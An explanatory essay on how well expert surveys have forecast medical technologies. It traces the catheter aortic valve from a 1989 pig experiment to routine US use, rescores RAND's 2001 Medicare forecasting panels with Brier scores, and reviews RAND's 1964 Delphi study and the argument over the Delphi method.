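# How well surveys of clinicians and researchers have forecast medical technology, and what that says about AI timeline surveys

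## What experts are asked and what counts as adoption

Expert elicitation means asking people with relevant knowledge for dates or probabilities in a set format, then combining their answers. In medicine, those people are mostly clinicians, scientists and engineers, and they are usually asked when a new drug, device or test will arrive. Health services want these forecasts because they must plan budgets, buildings and staff training well ahead. Japan has run such surveys every five years since 1971, looking up to thirty years into the future, and *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) also found British, Dutch, American, South African and Chinese exercises. Researchers now ask AI specialists the same kind of question, but medicine has the longer record, and many of its forecast dates have already passed.

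A survey question about when a device will "arrive" could refer to when it works in the laboratory, works in a patient, gets regulatory approval, is paid for by insurers, or is used by most hospitals. These events can be decades apart, and most hospitals may still not use a device after regulators approve it and insurers pay for it.

### The steps from laboratory to routine use

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart. For decades, the only effective treatment for severe cases was to open the chest, stop the heart and sew in a new valve. Doctors can now instead thread a replacement valve inside a collapsible metal mesh tube, or stent, through a blood vessel and expand it in place. Europeans mostly call this transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI), and Americans call it transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR).

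*The history of transcatheter aortic valve implantation* (De Jaegere, de Ronde and colleagues, 2020) dates the idea to February 1989, when Henning Andersen, a Danish doctor, heard a lecture on stents for the heart's arteries. He made a large stent from wire bought in a hardware store, mounted a pig's valve in it and crimped the assembly onto a second-hand balloon catheter. On 1 May 1989 he implanted it in an 80-kilogram pig without incident. Later attempts sometimes blocked the coronary arteries or let the valve slip, but the basic method worked.

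Thirteen years passed before anyone tried it in a patient, and much of the delay had little to do with engineering. Two leading American journals rejected Andersen's paper as too low a priority. Companies declined too, because their medical advisers, mostly heart surgeons, gave them reasons why it could not work. The small firm that finally licensed his patent turned to a different product and left the licence unused. In France the cardiologist Alain Cribier had a similar idea, tested it in cadaver hearts in 1994 and met the same refusals. Work sped up after his allies founded a start-up in July 1999 to develop the valve. The company began animal experiments in August 2000 and bought the licence to Andersen's patent in January 2001. On 16 April 2002, twenty months after those first experiments, Cribier treated the first patient, a 57-year-old man with severe heart failure. An expert in 1990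 who judged only the engineering could not have predicted the delay.

Cribier later recalled experts who had called his device a "totally unrealistic and stupid idea" that "would never work". This is weak evidence about expert forecasting in general. Cribier's device succeeded, his recollection appears in a history written by doctors who adopted the device early, and people rarely write histories of failed devices whose critics were right. None of these critics gave a date or a probability that anyone could now score.

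After the first patient, a small feasibility study treated 36 patients between 2002 and 2005, with a success rate of 75%. Two competing valves reached the European market in 2007 under the CE mark, which a device needs for sale there. By October 2010 doctors had treated more than 10,000 patients, according to *The Next Revolution* (Leon and Nikolsky, 2010), but the United States had still not approved either valve. American approval had to wait for PARTNER, a randomised pivotal trial, which is the large controlled study on which a regulator bases its decision. *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation* (Krane, Deutsch and colleagues, 2013) reports that the catheter valve did better than medical treatment in people too ill for surgery, and no worse than surgery in people for whom an operation was risky. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first valve in 2011.

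Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, decided separately whether to pay for the procedure. It began covering it on 1 May 2012, on condition that evidence continued to be collected in an approved registry or clinical study, according to CMS's *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* page. The procedure took seven more years to become routine. In 2019 American hospitals implanted 72,991 valves by catheter and 57,626 by surgery, the first year in which catheter implants outnumbered surgical ones, according to *STS-ACC TVT Registry of Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (2020).

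| Step | Date | Years since the first pig |
|---|---|---|
| Works in an animal | May 1989 | 0 |
| First patient | April 2002 | 13 |
| On sale in Europe | 2007 | 18 |
| First US approval | 2011 | 22 |
| Medicare pays, with conditions | May 2012 | 23 |
| More US catheter valves than surgical ones | 2019 | 30 |

A heart specialist asked in 1990 when the catheter valve would arrive could have correctly answered 2002, 2011 or 2019, depending on what counted as arrival. The order of events also differed between Europe and the United States, since European hospitals could buy the valves before the pivotal trial's results were published.

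Individual steps also have several dates. The 2011 approval rested on the trial in patients who could not have surgery. The FDA extended approval to patients at low surgical risk in August 2019 and to patients without symptoms in 2025. Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026) reports that Medicare did not lift its evidence condition for patients with symptoms until 11 September 2026, when it also began to cover patients without symptoms, but with that condition attached. In the Netherlands, whose doctors were among the first to use the device, de Jaegere and colleagues were still describing a dispute over reimbursement in 2020.

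Loose wording can instead make the date earlier. A forecast about "heart valves delivered by catheter" came true in 2000. *A Technical Review of Minimally Invasive Mitral Valve Replacements* describes how Philipp Bonhoeffer implanted one in a 12-year-old boy that year. It was a pulmonary valve, on the opposite side of the heart from the aortic valve, and did not help people with aortic stenosis.

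### Possible, common, and planned

Surveys often mix three questions that the catheter valve's history shows are separate: when a technology will be possible, when it will be common, and whether the respondent personally plans to use it. Capability means the technology can do the task, in a laboratory or in a trial. The valve reached that point in 1989 if a test in a pig counts, and in 2002 if it doesn't. Adoption means routine use by a stated share of clinics or patients.

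A forecast of adoption should give a share and say what it is a share of. In 2019 the catheter valve accounted for 56% of American aortic valve replacements. Its share of all Americans with severe aortic stenosis must have been smaller, because many people with the disease get no new valve. Leon and Nikolsky pointed out in 2010 that a significant proportion never had surgery because of their high risk. A forecast of "half of patients by 2019" would be right if it meant patients who had a valve replaced, and probably wrong if it meant everyone with the disease. The forecast needs a resolution criterion, an observable fact that settles whether it came true, such as "more catheter valves than surgical valves in the United States in a calendar year". "In practical use" is too vague to be a resolution criterion unless the survey also states how much use and where.

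Few of the old surveys distinguished capability from adoption so carefully. *Past speculations of future health technologies* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2017) collected the technologies that fifteen forecasting exercises had predicted between 1986 and 2010. They include the first effective HIV vaccine, the practical use of gene therapy for genetic disorders, and the widespread use of gene therapy for familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol. The vaccine item is about capability, the cholesterol item is about adoption, and the item on practical use could be either. Two respondents with the same expectations for gene therapy could give dates ten years apart because they read "practical" differently. The reviewers had to accept this mixture. Under their 2016 inclusion rule, a study had to give some timescale for the "development, adoption or impact" of the technologies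 it named.

Stated plans are another kind of evidence. They have the advantage that clinicians know more about their own intentions than about the whole profession, but they depend on other people's decisions. The team in Rotterdam that performed the first Dutch implantation in November 2005 needed permission from the Ministry of Health because the valve was not yet on the market, and the sixteenth Dutch hospital on de Jaegere and colleagues' list started doing the procedure only in October 2014. Surveys of plans also count doctors, whereas adoption is usually measured in patients. If 60% of cardiologists intend to use a device within five years and each of them uses it twice a year, nearly all patients will still get the older treatment.

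### Ways of asking

The simplest survey method is a one-off questionnaire. Each expert answers once, alone, and the organiser combines the answers, usually by taking the median (the middle answer when all are in order). This is cheap and reaches many people, but experts who misread a question or don't know a fact that a colleague knows get no chance to correct their answers.

The Delphi survey gives experts a chance to revise their answers after seeing the group's results. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Ted Gordon developed it in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that used it in 1964 for a well-known long-range forecast. Experts first answer a questionnaire anonymously, which is meant to stop a senior or forceful person from swaying the rest. A facilitator then sends them the group's results, typically the median and the spread, often with the reasons given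 by people at the extremes. The experts answer again, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds are finished. The facilitator has a good deal of influence, since the experts never meet and learn only what the facilitator passes on.

The usual face-to-face panel with voting is the nominal group technique, in which experts write down their views privately, present them in turn, discuss them and then vote, commonly in secret. Discussion spreads information faster than a questionnaire can, but it also allows rank and personality to influence the result. The private first step and the vote are meant to limit that influence.

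For all these methods, the choice of experts matters at least as much as the procedure. *US primary care in 2029*, a Delphi survey on machine learning in general practice, is typical in using a hand-picked panel that was not meant to represent the profession. Choosing experts who know the subject well does not remove the problem, since the people who best know a technology's problems have also staked their careers on it. Doos and colleagues cite an analysis by Gunther Tichy of a German Delphi survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat lower.

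Organisers must then choose what form the answers take. A single year is easy to give but hard to interpret, because it may be the year the expert finds most likely or the year by which the expert gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. With single-year answers, the result also depends on whether organisers take the median or the mean. If five experts expect waits of 5, 8, 10, 15 and 60 years, the median is 10 years and the mean almost 20. An answer of "never" can be counted in a median, as the longest wait, but not in a mean.

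A range conveys uncertainty only if the survey states how sure the expert should be, because "between 2005 and 2020" means something different at 50% confidence than at 90%. The third form fixes the year and asks for a probability, such as the chance that catheter valves will outnumber surgical ones in the United States by 2020. Others can score an answer of 30% once 2020 is over, but it doesn't give the probability for earlier or later years unless the survey asks about those too.

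### What is known about accuracy

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments on whether the extra rounds help. Compared with statistical groups, in which people answer separately and the researcher pools the answers, Delphi groups did better in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that talked freely, they did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These results suggest that some structure is better than none and that Delphi is one reasonable way to provide it. *US primary care in 2029* describes Delphi polls as more accurate than other forecasting methods, which is a stronger claim than this review supports.

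The tally counts wins but not their size, so it doesn't show how many years of error a second round removes. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original design in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they receive, and they suspect that a properly run Delphi would do better. They may be right, but the studies did not test this. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published in the same journal as their review, adds that validation studies are few and often omit the conditions they were run under. It is therefore hard to tell when Delphi helps most.

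There is even less direct evidence on medical forecasts. For a 2016 review, Doos and colleagues searched literature going back to 1947 for studies that predicted specific health technologies three to twenty years ahead. They found 15, of which 13 had consulted experts. They did not check whether the predictions came true, and their initial searches found only two earlier studies that had checked this for any health technology.

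One of the two studies followed cancer specialists who judged which new drugs would matter to Danish health care over five years. The specialists were good at identifying drugs that would have little effect, but they missed 37% of those that turned out to need official guidance. The other study, by Lerner and colleagues, reviewed 20 predictions about four technologies, including the catheter valve, and judged five to be wrong. That is not a bad result, though four technologies are too few to generalise from, and the predictions covered costs and health effects as well as uptake. The causes of the errors are more informative, and Lerner and colleagues blamed missing information on when the products would be available, unusual licensing and payment decisions, and the difficulty of predicting what insurers would pay. All of these problems arise after a device works but before it is in routine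 use.

The 2017 review by Doos and colleagues drew far more material from the same 15 exercises, extracting 896 topics and keeping 685 as health technologies. The 607 with a usable date had an average forecast horizon of 11.6 years. The average was under four years for researchers and more than thirteen for government agencies, so a comparison of their accuracy would have to allow for this difference. Since the exercises began in 1986 and half of the forecasts had horizons of ten years or less, many must have come due by the time the review appeared.

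The reviewers again left accuracy for later work, partly because many topics in the old questionnaires were little more than a title. They could not assign 33 of the 685 technologies to any type, and nobody could score the forecasts for those. They suggested that work on accuracy start with particular clinical areas, or with topics that had an obvious use in health care and a forecast date that had already passed.

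## How to score an old forecast, with the 2001 RAND panels as the example

Scoring old forecasts like those that Doos and colleagues collected requires several decisions, each of which can change the result. The scorer should make most of them before looking up what happened, because someone who already knows the outcome will tend to interpret the forecast to fit it.

A set of forecasts that RAND collected in 2001 for Medicare's administrators shows how much scoring decisions matter. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, reported that expert judges had found 15 of 17 forecasts at least roughly right. Scored strictly, the same forecasts did no better than answering 30% to every question.

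### The order of work

Scoring an old forecast starts with the resolution criterion. If the old question contains one, the scorer keeps it, even if a better one now seems obvious. If it doesn't, the scorer writes down the reading that most respondents probably had in mind, and a second reading to test afterwards. RAND's wording, "widespread clinical use", doesn't specify a share or a country.

The next step is to date the outcome from a record kept for another purpose, such as a regulator's approvals, a payer's decisions or a registry. The 2019 date for American catheter valves comes from a registry. Specialists' memories are a weaker source, because leading hospitals often adopt a device years before the rest.

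Some of the technologies will not have arrived yet. If a forecast gave the probability that one would arrive by a year that has now passed, the outcome is no, however close the technology now seems. If the year is still ahead, the score should leave the item out, and the number of such items should be reported. Forecasts of a date need more care. Suppose experts in 2000 expected ten devices by 2010, and six have arrived so far. The average delay of those six understates the average for all ten, because each of the missing four has already taken longer than any of the six.

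Many outcomes need a judgement, so the scorer should choose at least two judges, have them work separately, and report how often they disagree. The scorer should ask them what happened without showing them the forecast, because seeing it could affect how generously they judge the outcome. The original forecasters can explain what they meant by a question, but they shouldn't vote on whether they were right. Specialists know the facts best, but they may also be the most inclined to believe that a late technology is about to arrive, so it helps to add someone from outside the field, such as an administrator who sees the payment records.

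Only then choose a measure, and a simple rule for the experts to beat.

### Three measures and a rule to beat

The Brier score suits forecasts that give a probability for a fixed date. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to item i, as a fraction, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An expert who gave 80% to an event that happened and 30% to one that didn't scores (0.2² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.065. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

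Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 100% forecast of something that doesn't happen adds as much to the score as four forecasts of 50%. Experts also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. An expert who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.30 by rounding up to 100%.

Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes in groups. Put together all the forecasts near 30%, for instance, and see whether about 30% of the events happened:

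calibration gap = average probability in the group − share of the group that happened

If an expert gave 30% to each of twenty events and six happened, the gap between forecast and outcome is zero. If two happened, the gap is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the expert's forecasts were too high. Small groups of events are weak evidence of calibration, since a perfectly calibrated expert who gives 30% to each of five independent events has a 17% chance of seeing none happen. Good calibration also doesn't prove insight, because an expert can achieve it by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the events that happen.

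The waiting-time ratio is for forecasts that name a year:

waiting-time ratio = (year it happened − year of survey) / (year forecast − year of survey)

If an expert said in 1990 that the first patient would receive a catheter aortic valve in 2000, the forecast wait was 10 years. The actual wait was 12 years, because it happened in 2002, so the ratio of actual to forecast is 12/10 = 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too early. For a technology still missing in 2026, the same forecast would have a ratio of at least 3.6. As long as fewer than half the items are pending, we can still find the median by treating the pending ones as the largest ratios. We can't calculate an ordinary average while any are pending. An average also makes forecasts look too early overall when the errors are balanced. If one wait is twice as long as forecast and another is half as long, the ratios are 2 and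 0.5, which average 1.25.

Japan's long-running surveys have used a cruder measure, the realisation rate, which is the share of forecast technologies later judged to exist, regardless of when they were forecast to arrive.

Any of these scores should be compared with the score of a simple forecast. One option is to answer 50% every time. A base rate, the share of similar technologies that reached the same stage in an earlier period, is harder to beat. It should come from before the survey, since a rate calculated from the outcomes would use information the experts didn't have. The experts' improvement over the simple forecast is one minus the ratio of their Brier score to the simple forecast's. If the experts score 0.20 and the simple forecast scores 0.25, the experts did 20% better.

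### What the RAND panels did

*Health Status and Medical Treatment of the Future Elderly* (Goldman, Hurd and colleagues, 2003) describes the original project. Medicare's administrators wanted better projections of spending, and RAND needed numbers for a simulation of older Americans' health and costs. RAND convened a heart panel of six experts, a neurology panel of five, and further panels on cancer and ageing and on the organisation of care.

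The panellists first suggested possible breakthroughs in their own words. RAND's staff then searched the literature on the most promising ones, finding 12,136 titles on heart disease alone. Each panel met for a day and used a version of the nominal group technique to finalise its list of innovations, discuss the evidence and vote on how likely each innovation was within ten and twenty years, how much it would help patients and what it would cost. The median vote became the group's forecast.

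In 2017 and 2018, Shekelle and Goldman assembled new panels for Alzheimer disease and heart disease to assess the twenty-year forecasts. The panelists rated each forecast at home, then again after discussing it at a meeting. They rated four of the five Alzheimer forecasts "close to correct" and one "directionally correct", and gave the set a B+. They rated six of the twelve heart forecasts "close to correct", four "directionally correct" and two "not correct", and gave the set a B. They also named three important innovations that the 2001 panels had missed.

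### What counted as correct

"Close to correct" meant that a probable innovation had happened or was on track, or that an improbable one still looked unlikely by 2021 and research on it had continued. "Directionally correct" meant the forecast was partly wrong, for example because an expected breakthrough had met unforeseen difficulties but remained an active field. "Not correct" meant the innovation had failed to develop and few people were still working on it.

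These rules make it very hard for a forecast to fail. A panel that had given an Alzheimer vaccine a 90% chance could still have avoided a mark of "not correct", because laboratories were still trying to make one. The actual Alzheimer forecasts were all between 30% and 40%. None of the innovations looked likely by 2021, and research continued on all of them, so good marks were almost guaranteed. A panel that had given every innovation 5% would have earned the same marks as one that had given every innovation 45%, although their Brier scores would have been 0.0025 and 0.20.

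Read literally, the rules penalised even a correct prediction of failure, since a low forecast counted as close only if the field was still active. The judges didn't always apply them that way. They accepted the panel's forecast of 0–5% for transmyocardial revascularisation, in which surgeons make holes in the heart muscle to stimulate new blood vessels. But they disagreed about transplants of animal hearts into people, which the 2001 panel had put at 1–3%. Some thought the forecast directionally correct because research went on, and others thought it incorrect because they expected such transplants never to happen. Since the transplants have not happened, a forecast of about 2% is nearly perfect, whether or not they ever do.

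The choice of judges also made the scoring more lenient. Shekelle and Goldman had developed the forecasting method, and they also picked the judges and wrote the marking rules. They deliberately included some of the original panellists, who could remember what the questions had meant. *Prospects for Future Advances in Alzheimer's Diseases* (Shekelle, Aisen and colleagues, 2020) lists six specialists who met in June 2017 to make new forecasts, three of whom had served on the earlier RAND panels. The six probably also judged the old Alzheimer's forecasts. They gave drugs against amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, an 85% chance of helping to prevent the disease by 2037. People with that expectation were unlikely to call amyloid research a dead end in 2017. Two of the six also disclosed funding, fees or shares from drug companies.

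### The same forecasts, scored yes or no

For a Brier score, the outcome is 1 if the innovation was in widespread clinical use in the United States by the end of 2021, for the purpose the panel named, and 0 if it wasn't. Use in trials or a few leading hospitals doesn't count. Where the panel gave a range, the forecast is the midpoint, so 30–40% becomes 35%. One further heart entry, growth factors given alongside ordinary treatment for blocked arteries, drops out because the 2018 table lists it as already in use, without a probability.

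Shekelle and Goldman published marks, not outcomes, so some codes rest on judgement. All five Alzheimer's items are a no. Aducanumab, an antibody against amyloid, comes closest to an exception. The FDA approved it in June 2021, but few patients had received it by the end of that year. Improved prevention of heart disease is a no because the panel had in mind a 90% reduction. Implanted defibrillators and catheter ablation, which destroys the tissue that keeps an irregular heartbeat going, are both a yes because they had become ordinary cardiology. The two imaging items for patients with heart disease or its risk factors are a yes because the judges marked both close to correct in the published table. Pumps that assist a failing heart are a narrower yes.

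| Innovation | 2001 forecast | Judges' mark | In wide use by 2021? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alzheimer disease* | | | | |
| Better identification of people at risk | 30% | Close | No | 0.09 |
| Prevention based on amyloid | 40% | Close | No | 0.16 |
| Prevention with other drugs | 40% | Close | No | 0.16 |
| Treatment with vaccines and similar agents | 30% | Close | No | 0.09 |
| Treatment with cognition enhancers | 40% | Directional | No | 0.16 |
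| *Heart disease* | | | | |
| Improved prevention | 40% | Close | No | 0.16 |
| Imaging of everyone over 45 | 15% | Directional | No | 0.02 |
| Imaging of people with risk factors | 75% | Close | Yes | 0.06 |
| Imaging of people with heart disease | 50% | Close | Yes | 0.25 |
| Magnetic resonance angiography | 100% | Not correct | No | 1.00 |
| Implanted defibrillators | 30–40% | Directional | Yes | 0.42 |
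| Permanent heart-assist pumps | 50% | Close | Yes | 0.25 |
| Animal-heart transplants | 1–3% | Directional | No | 0.00 |
| Growth factors replacing other treatment | 10% | Close | No | 0.01 |
| Transmyocardial revascularisation | 0–5% | Close | No | 0.00 |
| Pacemakers or defibrillators for atrial fibrillation | 50% | Not correct | No | 0.25 |
| Catheter ablation for atrial fibrillation | 20% | Directional | Yes | 0.64 |

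The squared errors add up to 0.66 for the Alzheimer panel and 3.07 for the heart panel, giving Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.26. The Alzheimer panel did 47% better than it would have by always forecasting 50%, and the heart panel did 2% worse, although their grades differed by less than one letter.

A third of the heart panel's total error comes from magnetic resonance angiography, a scan that was supposed to replace threading a catheter into the heart's arteries to see blockages. The panel gave this a 100% chance. The judges thought the panel had the right general idea, since some specialist hospitals were already using a different scan instead of the catheter, but the panel had named the wrong scan. The item's error would have been 0.81 if the panel had said 90%, and only 0.25 if it had said 50%.

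The three heart forecasts of 50% cost 0.25 each whatever the outcome, so disputes about the pumps can't change the panel's Brier score. Other coding choices can:

| Change to the coding | Heart score | All 17 items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Catheter ablation counts as no | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Defibrillators count as no | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both count as no | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Imaging of people with risk factors counts as no | 0.30 | 0.25 |
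| Imaging of everyone over 45 counts as yes | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Magnetic resonance angiography counts as yes | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Magnetic resonance angiography left out | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The published paper is inconsistent about the two imaging rows. Shekelle and Goldman say in the text that the 75% forecast for people with risk factors was only directionally correct, but in the table they give that mark to the 15% forecast for the general population and mark the 75% forecast as close. The totals of six, four and two are the same either way, but the Brier score changes. If the 75% forecast was only directionally correct, that suggests the imaging had not become widespread, and counting the outcome as a no moves the heart panel from level with the 50% rule to clearly behind it.

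The Alzheimer score is more stable, but it still depends on the criterion. If FDA approval were enough, aducanumab would count as the treatment for established disease that was forecast at 30%, and the score would rise from 0.13 to 0.21.

Calibration is harder to assess with 17 items. Five forecasts were at 20% or below, averaging 10%, and one of those innovations arrived. Seven were between 30% and 40%, averaging 36%, and one arrived. Five were at 50% or above, averaging 65%, and three arrived. The middle forecasts look too high, but a calibrated panel would do that badly about one time in five, even if the seven outcomes were independent. They weren't, since several of the Alzheimer items relied on overlapping ideas about the disease.

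The panels score 0.219 over all 17 items, slightly worse than the 0.208 from answering 30% to every item. Any constant between 20% and 40% does at least as well as the panels. The choice of 30% benefits from some hindsight, because nobody in 2001 had a reason to pick exactly that number. Still, the panels' ability to tell likely innovations from unlikely ones barely made up for their largest errors.

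Shekelle and Goldman instead compared the panels with articles about the future of the two fields published around the same time. Most of the articles were too vague to score, and the more definite ones tended to be more optimistic than the panels. For example, Flower, Dreifus and colleagues predicted in 2000 that mechanical or pig replacement hearts would be commonplace by 2009. The panel's estimate of 1–3% was far better. This is good evidence that a panel with a voting procedure forecasts better than an enthusiastic article, but that is a lower standard than beating a base rate.

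### What the panels had meant by their percentages

All of these scores assume that a figure such as 40% was the probability of widespread use. Shekelle and Goldman described it that way in 2018, but in the 2003 report, Goldman and colleagues wrote that the heart panel had trouble with the question and that individual answers often ranged from 0% to 100%. They suspected that some members gave the chance that at least one patient would ever receive the treatment, while others gave the chance that any particular eligible patient would. RAND clarified the question for the later panels, and the answers were much closer together.

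For the neurology panel, the report defines likelihood as the fraction of the eligible population that will get the innovation. The panel's 40% for amyloid-based prevention therefore meant that four in ten high-risk people would be receiving it by 2021. Almost none were, so the Brier score is the same 0.13. On this definition the forecast was very optimistic, though Shekelle and Goldman described the Alzheimer panel as not very optimistic.

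Some of the heart forecasts might also be accurate if read the same way. As a probability, 20% was a poor forecast for catheter ablation, which became routine, but it might be a good estimate of the share of patients who would have the procedure. Checking this would require treatment figures for each eligible group, which the 2018 judges did not use.

The heart panel's forecast for defibrillators seems to have changed meaning between the two publications. In 2003, Goldman and colleagues gave 30–40% for people at risk who had not yet had a dangerous heart rhythm, including half of all heart-failure patients. They listed defibrillators as standard care for people who had already had one. The 2018 table attaches the 30–40% to patients with "clinical disease", the group already receiving the device. The judges may have scored a forecast that the panel never made.

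The 2001 panel gave transmyocardial revascularisation a 50% likelihood within ten years for patients who could not have ordinary treatment for blocked arteries, with individual answers from 10% to 100%. Its twenty-year figure was low because it expected newer technology to have replaced the procedure by then. Shekelle and Goldman scored only the twenty-year figure, so they presented a forecast of rise and decline as a successful prediction of failure, made when clinicians were enthusiastic about the procedure.

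### The innovations nobody forecast

The Brier score covers only the questions that were asked. The judges named three innovations that the 2001 panels had missed: brain scans that show amyloid and tau (two proteins involved in Alzheimer disease), heart valve replacement through a catheter, and cardiac resynchronisation therapy, in which a pacemaker coordinates the beating of the heart's two sides.

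The count of three omissions depends on a voting threshold. The Alzheimer judges agreed on their one omission without a vote. The heart judges proposed eleven and required a two-thirds majority, which only two reached. Drug-eluting stents and a new generation of oral anticoagulants were among the proposals that came closest without reaching it. Under a simple majority rule, the heart panel might have had more omissions, and its B grade might have been harder to defend.

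Treating each miss as a forecast of 0% would raise the heart panel's score to 0.36, but this would be unfair because the panel would get no credit for the many failed ideas it also left out. It is better to report the misses separately. By the coding above, the heart panel named five of the seven innovations that arrived.

Shekelle and Goldman suspect that the panels lacked the right people. The Alzheimer panel had no imaging expert, and the heart panel had no interventional cardiologist, a specialist who treats the heart through catheters. Some details fit this explanation. The heart panel also gave a low figure to catheter ablation, and the only new kind of valve it suggested was one grown from the patient's own cells on a frame.

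Adding a specialist might not have been enough, though. Shekelle and Goldman searched for articles from 1999 to 2001 about the future of both fields and found none that predicted the brain scans or the catheter valve. Cribier had not yet treated a patient with the valve, and an interventional cardiologist on the panel would have helped only if they were one of the few who believed in it. Specialists may also make more false predictions as well as more correct ones, if Tichy's finding about optimistic experts holds here too.

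### Forecasts that still need a score

Shekelle and Goldman did not have the resources to assess the cancer and ageing panel, whose twenty-year forecast period has now also ended. Some of the panel's answers cannot be scored. For telomerase inhibitors, drugs meant to stop cancer cells dividing without limit, Goldman and colleagues recorded the likelihood at twenty years as "0% if ineffective; 100% if effective", which no outcome could prove wrong.

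The neurology panel's other forecasts are more usable. It gave 60% to drugs that limit brain damage after a stroke, 70% to better drugs for depression, 25% to cell transplants for Parkinson's disease, 20% to stem cells after a stroke and 10% to preventing Parkinson's disease. If all five are scored as not having happened, their Brier score is 0.19. The score for all ten of the panel's forecasts is then 0.16, a little worse than for its Alzheimer's forecasts alone. The depression forecast is the most debatable. The panel required a 70% improvement in symptoms, compared with 50% for existing drugs, and no new drug in wide use has clearly achieved that. Without this forecast, the other nine score 0.13. Anyone scoring an old survey should include every question that can be scored, because a convenient subset may have been easier than the rest.

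The six specialists who met in 2017 were much more hopeful than the 2001 panel. Shekelle and colleagues report that they gave ten Alzheimer's innovations at least a 70% chance by 2037, whereas the 2001 panel had put none as high as 50%. The estimate for cognition enhancers, however, fell from 40% to 15%. Part of the new optimism may come from a change in the question, since the 2001 forecasts, as described in 2018, were about widespread clinical use, while the new ones are about being in clinical use, which is easier to achieve.

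Shekelle and colleagues support the new forecasts by arguing that the old ones were reasonably accurate. But the old Alzheimer forecasts all gave fairly low probabilities to things that did not happen, so we can learn little from them about how accurate a panel is when it says 85%. The paper also cites a survey in which 1,058 clinicians largely agreed with a nine-person panel about when coronary angiography is appropriate. This suggests that a small panel can represent its colleagues' opinions about current treatment, but it has no bearing on whether those colleagues can forecast twenty years ahead.

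One of the ten likely innovations, given an 80% chance, is "better control of CVD-like risk factors", such as high blood pressure. Whoever scores it in 2037 will have to decide how much improvement counts as "better".

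## Long-range surveys since 1964

RAND's 2001 panels produced seventeen scorable forecasts. By then, other organisations had spent almost forty years asking experts about hundreds of technologies at a time, and most of the dates they collected have now passed. The best-known finding from later assessments of several of these surveys is that about 70% of the topics in Japan's early national surveys eventually came true, at least in part. That figure leaves out when the technologies arrived, which anyone planning around a date needs to know, though people often read it as a measure of accuracy.

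### RAND's fifty-year forecast

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the new Delphi method to forecast the next fifty years. They approached about 150 people for six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Eighty-two answered at least one questionnaire, and more than half of those were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 of its members returned each one.

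Gordon and Helmer's study had no medical panel, and most of its medical items came from the panel on scientific breakthroughs. Members of that panel began by listing inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer cut the list to 49 and asked each member how likely each invention was to appear in each of several periods. They then calculated the year by which each member gave an invention an even chance of having appeared, and reported the median year and the range covering the middle half of the panel.

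The panel's answers sometimes changed a lot between rounds. Its median date for the widespread use of drugs that alter personality was 2050 at first, 2000 in the next round and 1983 in the last, when half the panel gave dates between 1980 and 2000. Gordon and Helmer reworded the question each time, and the panel's membership also changed, so they declined to say how much of the shift came from people changing their minds. Valium was among the most prescribed drugs in America in the 1970s, and whether the final forecast came true depends on whether a tranquilliser changes someone's personality or only calms them.

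Other medical items are easier to judge. The panel's median for effective, cheap and simple contraception was 1970, but the contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960. The median for a general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases was 1994. Nobody has produced one, so the waiting-time ratio is already at least 2.1.

Gordon and Helmer also turned the medians into short descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000 that left out the panel's uncertainty. They wrote that general immunisation "will be available" in the world of 2000, although a quarter of the panel had expected it in 2000 or later. They described transplants and artificial organs as common practice in 1984, also without qualification.

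Half a century later, RAND reviewed the exercise in a short magazine-style article, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020). It counted artificial organs and oral contraception among the many predictions that had come true, and the control of gravity and of ageing among those that had not. It did not mention that the forecast for artificial organs was for 1984. It did compare dates for world population, where the experts had been too cautious. They expected about 8 billion people in 2100, and the world had 7.8 billion by 2020. The medical forecasts were mostly too early.

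### The argument over Delphi

In 1974 RAND published an attack on the Delphi method, which it had invented, by one of its own researchers, Harold Sackman. He concluded that Delphi met neither the professional standards for opinion questionnaires nor the scientific standards for experiments on people. He objected that the questions were vague, that the experts were loosely chosen, and that nobody tested whether a second panel would give the same answers. He also argued that the agreement Delphi produces is partly manufactured, because people who see the group's median can save themselves trouble by moving towards it. He recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

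Several of these complaints apply to the personality-drug item. The range of answers narrowed from 66 years to 20, but the event remained ill-defined, so the growing agreement did not show that the panel knew more.

Defenders replied in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor, but argued that Sackman had blamed the method for its users' failings. The experiments that Rowe and Wright later reviewed lend his argument some support, but they mostly used short-term questions or facts the researchers could look up. Those tasks are very different from predicting the date of a vaccine thirty years ahead.

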